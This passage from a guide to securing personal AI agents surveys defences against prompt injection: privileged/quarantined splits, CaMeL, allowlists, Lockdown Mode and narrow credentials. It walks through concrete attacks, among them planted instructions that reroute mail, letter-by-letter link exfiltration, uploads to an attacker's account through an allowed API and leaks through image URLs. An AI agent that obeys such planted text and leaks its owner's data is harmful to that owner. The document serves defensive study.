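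When the owner asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`, then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and reports to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show `$VAR2` to the owner. Throughout, the privileged model receives only the variable names, not the text of the email or the summary. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check the choice and pass it to the privileged model, much as the program in the dentist example checks the form.

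Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to be complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and warned that a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Untrusted text can also still reach the owner, so an attacker could use a poisoned summary to ask them to paste a block of scrambled private data into a website in return for a funny picture.

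*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, describes another weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but an instruction hidden in the notes makes it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model can't see the address, so it sends the document to the attacker even though every step of its plan was correct.

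The team's answer was a system called CaMeL. According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before reading anything else. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor that checks plans before they run, explains that CaMeL tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the owner's rules, which typically allow mail only to trusted recipients. Bob's supposed address came from the notes, so if the owner's rules don't already list it as trusted, the interpreter can stop and ask.

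CaMeL records where each value came from and can refuse to use an outsider's value with the owner's authority. This addresses the problem in Hardy's story, where the compiler could not specify whose authority it was using. Hobbyists also gain privacy, because the quarantined model's task is easier and a small model on the owner's computer can do it. The company that runs the privileged model then never sees the owner's mail.

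The drawback is that somebody has to write and maintain the rules. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still has trouble with such policies, so it is hard to expect most hobbyists to manage them.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to limit what untrusted text can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, all based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern gives up some generality.

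| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Falsify the answer for that document |
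| Dual model | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model handles only variable names | Falsify the value of a variable |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the choice of action, but not the wording of the answer |

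Map-reduce is probably the easiest pattern for a hobbyist to copy. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. A model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself included in the email, but it can't make the agent search for other files.

They also analyze a mail and calendar assistant and conclude that fixing the plan in advance would barely reduce its usefulness, because a stranger's email should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. An attacker could still influence the content of those actions. If the owner replies to an attacker's email, hidden instructions could make the assistant look up something confidential and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. These assessments are qualitative and include no measured success rates.

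### Later designs

Much of the later work tries to recover the usefulness lost through strict separation. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) point out that the privileged model in Willison's design can't read the quarantined model's answers, which rules out any task where the next step depends on the content of the text. Their alternative lets the quarantined model pass restricted types of value to the privileged model, such as a yes or no. An owner who uses a form with fixed fields does much the same thing.

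*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows free text between the two agents but keeps it very short. The Explore Agent reads everything, follows what the Safe Agent, which has the tools, has done so far, and sends it hints of at most 100 or 200 characters. The design assumes that strong models have become hard to hijack with short messages. A separate model screens each hint for injections.

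Hu and colleagues compared Twin Agent with CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, the agent completed 61.9 percent of the tasks and 41.5 percent of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30.9 percent of the tasks. Twin Agent completed 62.9 percent, and 0.1 percent of the attacks succeeded. The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL, which was given three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten. CaMeL's developers had reported that it completed about 35 percent of the tasks, which is still far fewer than without a defence.

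Unlike Cheng and Tsao, Hu and colleagues also tested their defence against attacks designed to beat it. In software-repair tasks, they optimised malicious hints and planted instructions telling the Explore Agent to copy the hints word for word. The agent always did so in a separate test of that step. The screening model let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 (4.7 percent). When they ran those 11 cases five more times each, none of the attacks succeeded. This suggests that luck plays a large part, but an attacker can get more chances by sending the same message to many agents.

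### How the split fails

Free-text fields can carry injected content, as most of Cheng and Tsao's body summaries did. Willison advises treating anything the quarantined model writes as "potentially radioactive", no matter how many models have processed it since. If a form needs a comment field, it is safest for the controller to show the comment to the owner and withhold it from the acting agent.

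Free text can also carry private data out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which a quarantined model has access to private notes while it drafts a reply. An attacker's message makes it quote the notes in the draft, and the privileged model's plan then sends the draft unread. Tagging the notes and checking the tags before sending stops this. But the details of a refused request can reveal something about the notes if the attacker sees them, so it is safer to show only which tool the system blocked. A reader agent should have access to no private data other than the message it is reading.

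**Shared memory and files.** In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that work through OpenClaw's memory files. In the first stage, while doing an ordinary task, the agent came across an email, chat message, forum post or shop listing that suggested a plausible new rule, such as copying certain mail to an extra address. In the second stage, a fresh session received a harmless request, and the attacker did nothing further. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97 of 120 attacks succeeded when there was no defence, and 60 succeeded against an adaptation of Cheng and Tsao's split.

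The split cut the mail-copying attack from 21 successes in 30 trials to one, but the false shop listing only from 18 to 16. Ma and colleagues explain that the reader agent can turn a false rule into a structured fact, which reaches the acting agent intact. They built this version of the split themselves to compare it with their own defence, so Cheng and Tsao might have built a better one. Even so, restricting the reader agent's tools does nothing to stop the acting agent from relying on false information the reader agent passes on.

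Their own system, ZoneClaw, puts outside claims in a low-trust memory file that the planning and acting agents don't load. A gatekeeper agent moves a claim into trusted memory only if existing trusted content supports it. None of the 120 attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed 114 of the legitimate tasks. Another 30 attacks designed around the gatekeeper also failed. A hobbyist can get part of the benefit by giving each agent its own workspace and not letting the acting agent save anything from a form to its long-term memory. Ordinary files need the same care, because if the mail reader saves an attachment in a folder that the acting agent opens, the attacker's text reaches the acting agent without passing through the form.

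**One agent instructing another.** In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted a line in the database asking for the data to go to an outside email address. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including that line, into its request to the sending agent. The sending agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user, so it messaged Julie and also emailed the attacker.

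Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool. They tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without a defence, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering accounted for every attack that got past CaMeL.

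OpenClaw agents can make the same mistake if one can message or start another. OpenClaw advises denying the tools for this, `sessions_send` and `sessions_spawn`, but its documentation from before version 2.0 includes a sample profile for a public-facing agent that allows both. The sample limits the agent's view to its own session and any it has started, but an owner who copies it for a forum agent should still remove the two tools. The scheduled job and the checking program can do the handover without them.

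CaMeL's tags have to follow every route by which one value can affect another, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that they miss some. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains an instruction to do so. If the email doesn't, the program leaves the value alone, so "no" can keep its trusted label even though the email's content determined the outcome. An owner who relies on such a system has to trust its interpreter as well as its design.

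### What the split costs

The figures for lost tasks vary widely, partly because the tests differ. In the table, SWE-bench consists of software repair tasks and AssetOpsBench of industrial maintenance tasks.

| Design and test | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Successful attacks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and acting agent with JSON (Cheng and Tsao) | Not reported | 100% and 0%, on attacks chosen because they had succeeded |
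| Two agents with no communication, SWE-bench (Hu and colleagues) | 61.2% and 0% | 97.0% and 0% |
| Twin Agent, SWE-bench (Hu and colleagues) | 61.2% and 62.5% | 97.0% and 0%, or 4.7% for adapted attacks |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo (Hu and colleagues) | 61.9% and 30.9% | 41.5% and 0% |
| CaMeL on each of several agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 21.6 points fewer on AssetOpsBench | 12.9% and 0.2%, on the AgentDojo version |

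Two agents that can't communicate are useless for software repair, since the one with the tools never receives a description of the bug. CaMeL fails some tasks mainly because it commits to a plan before it reads any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs another can fetch it, but CaMeL can do so only if its plan allowed for that. Peters-Gill and colleagues also saw agents return data for the wrong machine or dates when the right data was missing, and the agent in charge continued without detecting the error.

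Stronger models perform better under these limits. For the two strongest that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered scores by 13.4 points instead of 21.6. But these models also needed it less, since without any defence the attacks succeeded 1.5 percent of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because attacks adapted to the model may be stronger than the benchmark's.

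Even Twin Agent, whose overall score did not drop, fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. It also cost about twice as much to run as a single agent on software repairs.

Setting up a split also takes work. The owner has to decide on the fields, write or find the program that checks them, and give both agents a tool for the handover, as Cheng and Tsao did. CaMeL also needs a description of the exact format of every tool's output, because its program has to handle data that the model hasn't seen. OpenClaw's settings add to the difficulty. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that its rules can apply globally or to one agent, session or tool, and that they override one another in a complex order. An owner can end up with a policy that passes an audit but isn't what they intended.

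For most hobbyists, CaMeL is probably too much work for what it adds. Moving the forum to its own agent is much easier, because that agent doesn't need to pass anything on. A mail reader with a short form is worth building for the few kinds of message the owner wants handled automatically, such as appointments and deliveries. For other messages, the mail reader can show its summary to the owner, who then tells the acting agent what to do.

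## Limiting where the agent can send data

Splitting the work between agents keeps most of an attacker's text away from private data, but some will probably get through, as it did in most of Cheng and Tsao's summaries. An owner can also limit where each agent can send data. Then, if the acting agent obeys a planted instruction to steal a tax return, it can't send the return to the attacker.

Willison considers outward communication by far the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict without making an agent much less useful. Private data is usually the reason for having a personal agent, and strangers' text arrives by too many routes to block them all. In one attack he describes, a message to a company's support desk automatically became a ticket, which a programmer's coding agent then read. An agent usually needs to send data to far fewer places, and the owner can list them.

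Limiting where an agent can send data works even when the model doesn't recognize an attack. In a February 2026 security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup. One step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a program looking for injections would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have helped, such as blocking the request or keeping the credentials out of reach. Hobbyists who paste setup prompts from tutorials take the same risk.

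*Silent Egress* (2026) also found that defences in the prompt gave limited protection against planted instructions to leak data, while a list of permitted domains blocked every attempt in its experiments. That result depends on the attacker's domain being clearly outside the list, as it was in these tests.

A network limit is still useful even though the newest models resist known injections well. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in Claude Code. Willison still worries that an agent might install a software package for an apparently good reason and that the package might then steal the data itself. Once the package is running, the model's resistance no longer matters, but a network limit still applies.

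### Listing the outward paths

The inventory shows which tools can send data out. The owner now needs to work out each path the data could take:

| Path | How data can leave | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | The agent puts stolen text in an address, and the server logs it | Permit only named sites |
| Search queries | The agent searches for the stolen text, or gives the search tool an address to open | Remove search from agents that hold private data |
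| Images | The app that displays the agent's message loads an image from the attacker's server | Turn off outside images |
| Links | The owner clicks a link containing the text, or a chat service fetches it for a preview | Turn off previews and avoid links the agent has composed |
| Mail and chat | The agent writes to the attacker | Permit only named recipients |
| Code pushes and public replies | The agent publishes the text where the attacker can read it | Remove write access |
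| Model provider | The agent uploads files to someone else's account with the provider | Permit only the functions and account the agent uses |

In September 2025 Abi Raghuram showed that the search tool in Notion, a note-taking service, also accepted web addresses. According to Willison, hidden text in a PDF could make Notion's agent put a list of clients into a web address and pass the address to the search tool.

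Link previews can leak data even if nobody clicks the link. Many chat services fetch any link in a message to show its title and picture, and Willison (2024) explains that this request can carry private data to an attacker's server. PromptArmor, a company that looks for security flaws in AI products, found that OpenClaw was vulnerable to this by default when it used Telegram. A network filter on the owner's machine can't stop the leak if the chat service makes the request, because the agent has only sent a message to Telegram, which the owner permits.

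Some model providers also run tools on their own servers, such as the web fetch tool Anthropic offers developers. A filter on the owner's home network can block the connection to Anthropic but not the tool's requests to other sites, so the owner has to set the tool's own list of allowed domains. Even a product with a built-in network filter may not apply it to every tool. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that web search and web fetch bypass the network controls in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work.

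### An allowlist outside the model

Once the list is complete, the owner blocks every destination except those the agent needs. A program outside the model has to enforce this. For example, NVIDIA's open-source package NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, and its enforcement component, OpenShell, intercepts the sandbox's network requests.

Suppose the agent tries to open an airline's website that isn't on the list. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes what happens:

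1. OpenShell blocks the connection and logs the attempt.
2. The owner opens a monitoring screen with the command `openshell term` and sees the site's name, the port (a number that identifies the type of connection) and the program that made the request.
3. The owner approves or denies the request.
4. If the owner approves, OpenShell adds the site to the running policy.

The owner makes the decision without the model, and a request made while the owner is asleep stays blocked. But the approval screen shows only the destination and not the data the agent wants to send, so an owner who approves a familiar name may still be approving data theft. Approvals can also outlast the task, because rebuilding or cloning a sandbox keeps its current policy. It makes sense to review the list of approved sites occasionally and remove those the agent no longer needs.

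NemoClaw's rules can limit which programs reach a site and what they can do there. One rule in the baseline policy lets OpenClaw download plugins from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, but the rule doesn't allow uploads or cover other programs in the sandbox. Many optional rules have a "read" setting, which permits only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to load a page. This prevents ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry stolen text in its address.

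During setup, the owner chooses a tier, which adds further permissions to the baseline:

| Tier | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Restricted | Nothing by default |
| Balanced, the default | Several software libraries and web search |
| Open | Messaging services, Outlook, Jira and others |
| Personal | Any site or device reachable on ports 80 and 443, which web traffic normally uses |

The name "Personal" could easily mislead a hobbyist. This tier lets the agent reach almost the whole web without an approval prompt, as well as other devices on the home network through the same ports. NVIDIA warns that the agent can send files or any credentials in the sandbox to any service, and recommends the tier only for trusted prompts and data. The owner can't remove this broad access without changing tiers. For an agent that reads strangers' text, Restricted is the best starting point, and the owner can add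 destinations as tasks fail.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI applies similar limits in ChatGPT through an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for several organisational plans, and the company began extending it to personal accounts in June.

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, meaning copies that OpenAI already holds. If an attacker gets the model to request an address containing private data, the request never leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server has nothing to log. The mode also turns off:

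- deep research, which searches many sources and writes a report;
- agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites;
- file downloads for data analysis;
- network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT may also stop showing images in ordinary replies. On personal accounts, the mode blocks any live connection to an outside service, or change made through one, that conflicts with its protections.

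The mode doesn't stop prompt injection itself. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that instructions in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Data could also leak through apps the user has enabled, unexpected combinations of features or newly discovered techniques. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a user can switch it off for a single chat.

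OpenAI says Lockdown Mode is for people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection, and is "not intended for everyone". In February it gave executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples, and said most users didn't need it. Willison approves of the design because it relies on fixed rules instead of another model's judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against a determined attempt to steal data.

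OpenAI's description of the intended users seems too narrow for personal agents. An agent with access to years of a hobbyist's mail handles sensitive data, whether or not the hobbyist is prominent. Lockdown Mode won't protect an OpenClaw installation, even one that uses an OpenAI model, because OpenClaw makes its own web requests from the owner's machine. The owner has to set up equivalent limits on that machine.

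### How permitted paths have leaked data

Three failures in 2026 show how data can leave through a path that the designers have deliberately permitted.

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and lets that code contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release in January, describes a test with a folder of confidential property files. A document with hidden instructions supplied the key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded a loan estimate to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination domain, not whose account would receive the file.

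The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found this route in Claude's chat product, as Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes. PromptArmor reports that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw without fixing it. After the Cowork disclosure, Anthropic added a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic. It passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued to the virtual machine they came from, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function the agent can reach through it.

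In July, the problem was a rule about which web addresses Claude's web fetch tool could open. The rule stopped the model from composing an address out of private data by allowing only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page the tool had already opened. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. By following one link after another, Claude spelled out private details about the user.

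Claude leaked the information through its choice of links, without composing any of the addresses itself. Each page had 26 links, so spelling a ten-letter surname took only ten requests. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way, and showed the trap only to Claude, so a person checking the site wouldn't have seen it. Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages, and said it had already found the problem internally. This fix makes the tool less useful for research, which relies heavily on following links.

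The third failure involved Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a user's Microsoft mail, files and Teams chats. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* says that the agent asks for approval before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May, found that the agent sent messages to the user's own account immediately, without asking for approval. These messages could contain images from outside websites. A poisoned skill made the agent put download links for the user's files into the image addresses. When the user opened the message, their mail or chat program requested the images, and the attacker's server received the links, which let anyone download the files.

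The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. The design wrongly treated a message to the user as private, even though opening it could contact an outside server. Blocking outside images in the agent's messages would stop data from leaving this way. PromptArmor didn't report a fix from Microsoft, but suggested that administrators block downloads of sensitive files, which also stops people from printing them or opening them in apps such as Word.

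### Checking a permitted destination

A permitted destination is safe only if strangers can't read or receive what arrives there. An owner can check each entry against several ways in which this goes wrong:

- **Anyone can have an account.** An attacker can supply their own key, as with Claude Cowork.
- **The site publishes what it receives.** This includes forums, public code repositories and support tickets that the attacker can open.
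- **The site passes requests on.** Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* describes an attack through a permitted Bing image-search address, which fetched any other address it received.
- **The site exists to record requests.** Willison reports that Google's coding tool Antigravity permitted webhook.site by default, where anyone can create an address and see what arrives there.
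- **The site has changed hands.** Salesforce still permitted images from a domain that had expired. Security researchers registered it and received customers' data.

The same checks apply to helper programs outside the sandbox. A separate Copilot Cowork flaw, which Microsoft fixed by August 19, let a script inside the sandbox make a file-syncing service fetch any address. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* shows how an attacker could use this to send commands into the sandbox and get data out.

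Even a cautious baseline policy needs checking. According to NVIDIA's documentation, an early NemoClaw policy let any program in the sandbox contact Telegram's bot service. The rule covered every bot's address, so a malicious script could probably have sent data to an attacker's bot. NVIDIA has since removed Telegram and GitHub from the baseline, but the current version still lets OpenClaw send data to ClawHub, where strangers publish skills. An attacker might be able to use that permission to publish stolen text from the attacker's own account. An owner who doesn't install skills in the sandbox can try excluding ClawHub, although NVIDIA doesn't support features that depend on an excluded entry.

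### The home agent's destinations

After the split into three agents, the home agent needs surprisingly few destinations:

| Agent | Destinations | What the owner still has to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forum agent | Model provider and forum | What the agent knows, because its posts are public |
| Mail reader | Model provider | Which functions and account it can use there |
| Acting agent | Model provider, mail, calendar and Telegram | Recipients, calendar guests, link previews and outside images |

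The mail reader doesn't need a connection to the mail service, since a scheduled job gives it each message. All three need to connect to the model provider, so the owner should avoid the mistake in Claude Cowork's original filter, which permitted every function on the provider's domain. NVIDIA's current rule for its own models is much safer. It permits only listing the models and sending them text, and it keeps the owner's key outside the sandbox.

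The mail tool needs its own list of permitted recipients in addition to the list of permitted websites, because the mail service will deliver to any address. Calendar invitations need the same limit on guests. On Telegram, the acting agent should be able to write only to its owner, with link previews turned off.

A NemoClaw policy applies to a whole sandbox. If all three agents share one, the acting agent can also reach the forum, because the policy has to allow it for the forum agent. The forum agent therefore needs its own sandbox. If the owner also wants help with research on the open web, another agent can do it without access to anything private.

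An allowlist can't prevent leaks through the public forum, because it has to include the forum for the agent to post there. OpenAI advises against letting an agent make changes through an app unless the user can confirm that the effects are hidden from a malicious actor, which is impossible for a public post. Limiting the agent to voting wouldn't fully solve the problem either. An attacker could publish a reply for each letter of the alphabet and get the agent to spell out a secret through its votes, much as Paul's links did.

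The process that runs the forum agent must therefore hold no private data or passwords, even in its settings, except the key the agent needs for its forum account. Anyone who steals that key should only be able to post as the agent until the owner replaces it.

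## Giving the agent narrow credentials and its own accounts

A list of permitted sites controls which services an agent can reach. What the agent can do there depends on its credentials, the secrets a service accepts as proof of identity. The home agent has a key for its model provider, a token for its Telegram bot, a mail login, a key for the forum, and the browser cookies that keep it logged in to websites.

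A valid credential doesn't show who prompted a request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains this problem for OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask a user to let one app use their account with another service. The user approves one or more scopes, such as reading a calendar, and the service issues an access token. Within those scopes, the service can't distinguish actions the owner asked for from actions caused by an attacker's email or the agent's misunderstanding. Anyone who can steer the agent can therefore use all its credentials without stealing them.

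Theft is worse, because a thief can use a copied credential from another computer, where the owner's network limits don't apply. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, note that the severity of an attack depends partly on whether the owner has connected sensitive accounts or logged-in browser sessions. Most of these credentials have a narrower replacement:

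| Credential | What it lets someone do | Narrower replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider key | Run up charges on the owner's account | A separate key with a spending limit |
| Telegram bot token | Read messages to the bot and write as the bot | None needed, since the bot is already a separate account |
| Mail password | Read, send and delete mail, and reset passwords on other sites | A read-only token or a separate mailbox |
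| Browser session | Act as the owner on that site | A profile with no saved logins |
| Code-hosting token | Read and change the owner's projects | A separate account with access to one project |
| Forum key | Post as the agent | None needed |

### Five steps for each credential

The owner can go through the same steps for every credential the agent still needs:

1. Create a separate account for the agent, if the service allows it.
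2. Choose the narrowest permission that covers the task.
3. Set an expiry date.
4. Set a spending limit, if the credential can cost money.
5. Revoke the credential once as a test, and check that it has stopped working.

If the agent has its own account, the owner can revoke its access without losing their own. Auth0's *Securing OpenClaw*, a checklist from a company that sells login services, adds that separate credentials make it possible to monitor the agent's activity separately from the owner's and to limit its request rate. For chat services tied to a phone number, OpenClaw suggests giving the agent its own number.

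OpenClaw's setup process makes it easy to give an agent the owner's existing credentials. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that setup starts by scanning the computer for AI logins and keys the owner already has. Accepting one saves a few minutes, but the agent then shares a credential with the owner's other work. Creating a new key is better, and version 2.0 can manage model keys separately for each agent.

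Choosing the narrowest permission is difficult, partly because the developer often makes the choice instead of the owner. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permissions, called scopes, that Google publishes for 517 APIs, the interfaces programs use to access its services. When Google lists several scopes for an operation, any one of them is enough, and the developer chooses which to request. If the developer picks a broad scope, everyone who installs the tool grants that broad access. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a study by Dimova and colleagues in which 18.5 percent of OAuth deployments on the web requested unnecessary scopes. A tool for summarising mail doesn't need permission to send or delete it, so an owner who sees those permissions on the consent screen is better off with another tool.

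An expiry date protects an owner who forgets about a token, but a scheduled job may occasionally stop working because its token has expired. A spending limit also protects against the agent's own mistakes, since an agent stuck in a loop can use up a lot of paid model time overnight.

The test is worth doing because revocation can fail without any visible sign. OSV's *CVE-2026-45005* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes such a failure in OpenClaw's webhooks, which are addresses that other services call to start a task. Before version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw kept old webhook secrets in memory after the owner had replaced them, so someone with an old secret could still start tasks. Running programs can cause the same problem. In the current version of OpenClaw, a background command keeps the credentials it started with until it exits, so the owner has to stop the command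 as well.

### A code-hosting token that can only propose changes

If the owner wants help with a hobby project on GitHub, a separate coding agent should do the work, because the acting agent has private files and could publish them in a public project.

GitHub's fine-grained tokens can be limited to chosen repositories, with read or write access set separately for each kind of data. But no permission covers only proposing a change, which an agent does by pushing a branch (a separate line of work) and opening a pull request. The permission to push a branch also lets the agent push to the main branch or merge its own pull request, unless a repository rule prevents this. The owner therefore needs a rule requiring another person to approve every change to the main branch.

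The rule works best if the agent has its own GitHub account. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so the agent can't approve its own work, but the owner can. If the owner shares only one repository with the agent's account, even a broad token for that account can't reach the owner's other private repositories.

OpenClaw 2.0 can assign a GitHub identity to each agent. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for 2.0, explains that the identity applies only to GitHub's command-line program and API. Git, which does the pushing, still uses its own login, and on a computer where the owner also writes code, that login may well be the owner's. The owner can check this by telling the agent to push a harmless change to the main branch and confirming that GitHub refuses it.

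An attacker who steers this agent can still read the whole repository, fill it with junk branches and propose a change with a flaw that the owner misses when approving it. If the project automatically tests new branches, the agent's code may also run with access to any secrets those tests use before the owner reviews it.

### Mail access that can read and draft but not send

The acting agent could send mail only to permitted recipients. A stricter option is to let it only write drafts, which the owner sends from their own mail app.

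Gmail has a read-only permission, which suits the scheduled job that passes new messages to the mail reader. It has no draft-only permission, because the permission for managing drafts also allows sending, so the software that holds the token has to block sending. One way is to deny the agent the MCP server's sending tool, but an agent with a shell might find the token on disk and send mail without the tool. It is safer to keep the token under another user account on the computer, in a small program that can only save drafts.

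An attacker can still influence a draft's contents. A changed account number in a reply about an invoice is easy to miss, and a draft with an externally hosted image might leak data when the owner opens it, as messages did in Copilot Cowork.

Even read-only access to the owner's mailbox is dangerous, because a thief with the token could request password resets for the owner's other accounts, read the reset emails and take over those accounts. The owner can avoid this by giving the agent its own mailbox and setting a filter to forward only certain messages, such as those from the dentist and delivery companies. The agent then has no credential for the main mailbox. This is probably the best option for most hobbyists, since it needs no programming and works with almost any mail provider.

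### A browser profile with no saved logins

None of the three agents in the split has a browser. If the owner adds a fourth agent for research on the open web, it can use a browser profile that has never been used to log in to anything.

In July 2026, OpenClaw advised turning off browser sync and password managers in the agent's profile, since either could bring the owner's saved passwords into that profile. It also warned against assuming that attaching the agent to an already open Chrome window is safer, because the agent can then act as the owner on any site where the owner is logged in through that window.

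If the agent browses with an empty profile, a malicious page can't make it buy anything with a stored card or read the owner's messages. The page can still get the agent to download a harmful file, fill in forms, open accounts under invented names or return false information to the owner. The page could also get the agent to send out whatever is in its session, so the owner shouldn't include private details in a research request.

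The owner has to keep the profile empty, because once the agent logs in to a site for one task, the login cookie usually remains for the next task. A site that needs a login should have its own profile, ideally with an account created for the agent.

### How OpenClaw stores secrets

Narrow credentials are still worth stealing, and early versions of OpenClaw made them easy to steal. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes a single plaintext file of keys that every skill could read. A campaign called ClawHavoc targeted that file, and by February 2026 researchers had found more than 800 malicious skills, about a fifth of those on ClawHub. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* describes skills that got owners to install "AuthTool", a supposed utility that stole browser passwords, cloud credentials and the contents of the macOS Keychain.

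Version 2.0 has a central store for secrets. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* distinguishes two kinds of entry:

- **Protected secrets** are write-only. After saving one, the owner can't display it again, and OpenClaw uses it only where a setting refers to it or through a proxy described below.
- **Agent-readable entries** go in plain text to commands that the agent runs directly on the owner's machine. The agent can print them, save them or send them elsewhere.

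A key for a paid service should almost always be a protected secret. The agent can request a new key through a masked prompt, which keeps the key out of the conversation and transcript.

The word "protected" describes what OpenClaw gives the agent, not how it stores the values on disk. In September 2026, OpenClaw warned that it stores them unencrypted in a database file. File permissions keep out other users of the computer, but the home agent's shell runs under the owner's user account and can probably open the file. OpenClaw's *Secrets* says that the store doesn't stop an agent with direct command access from reading files, and that the sandbox is meant to do that. Owners who want stronger storage can connect a password manager such as 1Password or Bitwarden.

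Someone who has upgraded OpenClaw may also still have plaintext keys in old settings files and backups. Settings can point to a stored secret instead of containing it, but before 2.0 OpenClaw made this optional for each credential and still accepted plain text. The command `openclaw secrets audit --check` looks for leftover plaintext in OpenClaw's own files, and OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* advises owners not to consider the move to stored secrets complete until the command finds none. Some credentials can't be moved, including the renewal tokens behind many OAuth logins, so the owner has to protect those by isolating the agent from the files that contain them.

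Narrow permissions work only if the service enforces them correctly. OSV's *GHSA-8mh7-phf8-xgfm* (2026) records that an OpenClaw status command could return secret values to clients that had only read permission. OpenClaw has fixed the bug.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a program that holds a secret and uses it for the agent, so that the agent never sees it. OpenClaw 2.0 includes one, the secret egress proxy, which is off by default. With an OpenAI key, it works like this:

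1. The owner saves the key as a protected secret and names `api.openai.com` as the only site that may receive it.
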